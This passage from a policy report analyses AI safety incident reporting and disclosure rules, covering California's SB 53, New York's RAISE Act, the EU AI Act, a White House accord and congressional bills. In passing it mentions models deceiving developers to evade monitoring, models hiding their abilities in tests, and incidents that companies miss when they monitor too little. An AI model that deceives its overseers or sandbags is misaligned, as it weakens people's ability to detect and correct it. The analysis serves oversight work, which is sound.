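A government can also pay for reporting. Few American hospitals volunteered quality data until a 2003 law tied reporting to payments from Medicare, the federal health program for older people. The law cut the annual payment increase by 0.4 percentage points for hospitals that didn't report ten quality measures. Reporting was still voluntary, but about 98% of eligible hospitals took part. A hospital that received $50 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care would have lost about $200,000 by not reporting, a small amount relative to its budget. Congress later raised the penalty to 2 percentage points.

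Suppose companies in the earlier model, where disclosure has a fixed cost c, receive a payment r for disclosing. The threshold below which they stay silent then falls from 2c to 2(c − r). With a cost of 0.1, a payment of 0.05 halves the share of silent companies from 20% to 10%, and a payment of 0.1 brings it to zero. The payment only has to cover the cost of disclosing. It doesn't have to compensate the worst company for its bad reputation, because once every other company discloses, readers will assume the worst of the one that doesn't.

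Paying companies to report works less well if their costs differ, because the payment has to cover the highest cost. A company with many incidents may face far more legal risk than others, so it may be the last to accept. Payment also doesn't ensure complete reports. In *Hospital Quality Data* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that Medicare had no ongoing process for checking whether hospitals had submitted data on all the patients they should have.

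Medicare had leverage because almost every hospital depended on it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make safety reporting a condition of government contracts. That could influence the large American companies, but it would give developers without American government customers, such as DeepSeek, no reason to report.

### When is volunteering not enough?

The case for compulsory reporting is strongest when one missing company could change the conclusion, only the companies have the information, and those with bad results are more likely to refuse. Serious incidents involving internal AI agents meet all three conditions, because the worst case matters more than the average, outsiders can't observe the incidents, and a company's legal risk grows with the number of incidents.

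Compulsory reporting is less necessary for information that outsiders can check themselves, such as how released models perform in tests or whether a company has published a whistleblower policy. It is less clear whether companies should have to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that these belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties would produce too many unimportant reports and might make companies share less with each other. It also warns against deadlines so short that companies have to report before they understand what happened. These concerns are reasonable, although the forum's members are the companies that would have to report. A regulator could address some of the concerns by requiring a short notice first and a full analysis later.

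A rule could require companies to report to a regulator, which would publish only totals, as bank regulators do for problem banks. This would remove the bias that arises when companies refuse to report, without revealing trade secrets.

### What current laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest models, but most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU and adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

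| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties for new models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports of serious incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
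| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new model it releases, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The public doesn't see those summaries or individual incident reports, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized totals. Those totals could become the first American figures on AI incidents that don't depend on which companies volunteered.

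The totals will still leave out a great deal, because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the company is the first to judge. Many of the incidents that companies described to METR in its 2026 pilot might not qualify, so a total of zero wouldn't mean that agents had behaved well.

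SB 53 also leaves the choice of tests largely to the company, which must describe its methods and follow them. Companies may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must keep the original for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The rule for redactions in voluntary studies is similar. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

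The EU AI Act goes further on testing. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They give most of their documentation to the authorities, not the public. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each such model and, in most cases, to use outside evaluators. The code requires "appropriate" access for those evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define it. They propose three levels, from querying the model to full access to its internal workings, and think each matches one of the standards the code mentions. Until somebody settles which level applies, a company could claim to comply while giving evaluators very little access.

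Reporting rules also leave a gap for models that companies use only internally. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so European regulators may not learn about an incident at that stage. This makes SB 53's summaries of internal risks valuable, even though only the state sees them.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In October, the White House's AI task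 force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31.

The auditors may improve safety at these companies, but their findings won't represent the industry. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that all six signatories are American. Five of them are among the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, where they average 1.78, compared with 1.27 for all nine. Averaging only these five would therefore overstate the nine-company average by 0.51, nearly as much as averaging only the companies that answered the index's survey. The accord's auditors report to a board committee, which doesn't by itself make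 their results public. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, so signing may reflect what they were already doing more than what the accord changed.

Two weeks earlier, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate for more. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that audits must be compulsory and independent. By then, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

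*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
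| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A company needs approval before it releases a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Testing before internal use as well as before release |

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could continue its incident totals under any of them.

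The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce selection bias because companies could not refuse to take part, choose which models the evaluators see, or skip the tests. It would also cover internal use, filling the gap in European law. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The public would benefit only if the government published the findings, which it hasn't always done with its own AI tests.

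### Could compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a duty to disclose test results can leave the public with less information than no duty at all, because a company that doesn't test has nothing to disclose.

Suppose again that companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that no company knows its score until it runs a test, which costs 0.05. Disclosure is free, and readers can't see whether a silent company has run the test.

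If disclosure is voluntary and no company has tested, readers value each company at 0.5. A company that runs the test can publish a score above 0.5 and hide one below it. Half the time it publishes a score, which averages 0.75, and the other half readers still value it at 0.5. It can therefore expect 0.625, or 0.575 after paying the test's cost of 0.05. That is more than 0.5, so every company runs the test. Readers then realize that silent companies are hiding bad results, and unraveling leads all of them to disclose. After paying for the test, the average company ends up with 0.45, less than if no company had tested. But no company can gain by skipping the test, because readers would assume it was hiding a terrible score.

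Now suppose the law requires companies to publish any result they have, and they obey. Readers then know that a silent company hasn't run the test, so they value it at 1/2. Testing would leave a company with 0.45 on average, so no company tests and the public learns nothing.

The example assumes that companies test only to impress readers, but they also test to find and fix problems in their models. If that were worth 0.08 to the average company, more than the test costs, it would run the test even if it had to publish the result. A duty to publish is most likely to discourage tests that are expensive, embarrassing and of little commercial use, such as a search for signs that a model is hiding its abilities.

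Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of the information that firms already have, but voluntary disclosure encourages firms to look for more, because they can keep quiet about bad news. In their model, this conflict disappears if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, because a firm then gains nothing by hiding a risk. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, which could have a similar effect if companies had to pay regardless of fault and could afford the damages.

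The most direct solution is to require companies to run the test as well as report the result. In the example, every company would then pay 0.05 for the test and publish its score, as in the voluntary case. The EU AI Act already requires testing for the riskiest models, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow their own plans.

A company that must report its results could still choose a weak test. Suppose ten models have a dangerous ability, which a thorough test finds 90% of the time and a cursory one only 30%. The public would hear about nine dangerous models on average if companies used the thorough test, but only three if they used the cursory one, even though every company had obeyed the law. Regulators therefore need to specify how thorough a test must be, or have someone other than the company run it.

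Incident reporting has the same weakness, because companies only have to report what they notice. A company that has 10 serious incidents and detects 80% of them will report 8, while one that has 20 and detects 20% will report 4. The second company looks twice as safe even though it had twice as many incidents, which gives the first a reason to monitor less. To remove this incentive, a law could set a minimum standard for monitoring and require companies to report what share of their agents' activity they monitor. Regulators could also plant simulated incidents, as METR's researcher in effect did at Anthropic, and measure what share each company catches. In this example, they could divide each company's reported count by its detection rate to recover the true totals of 10 and 20.
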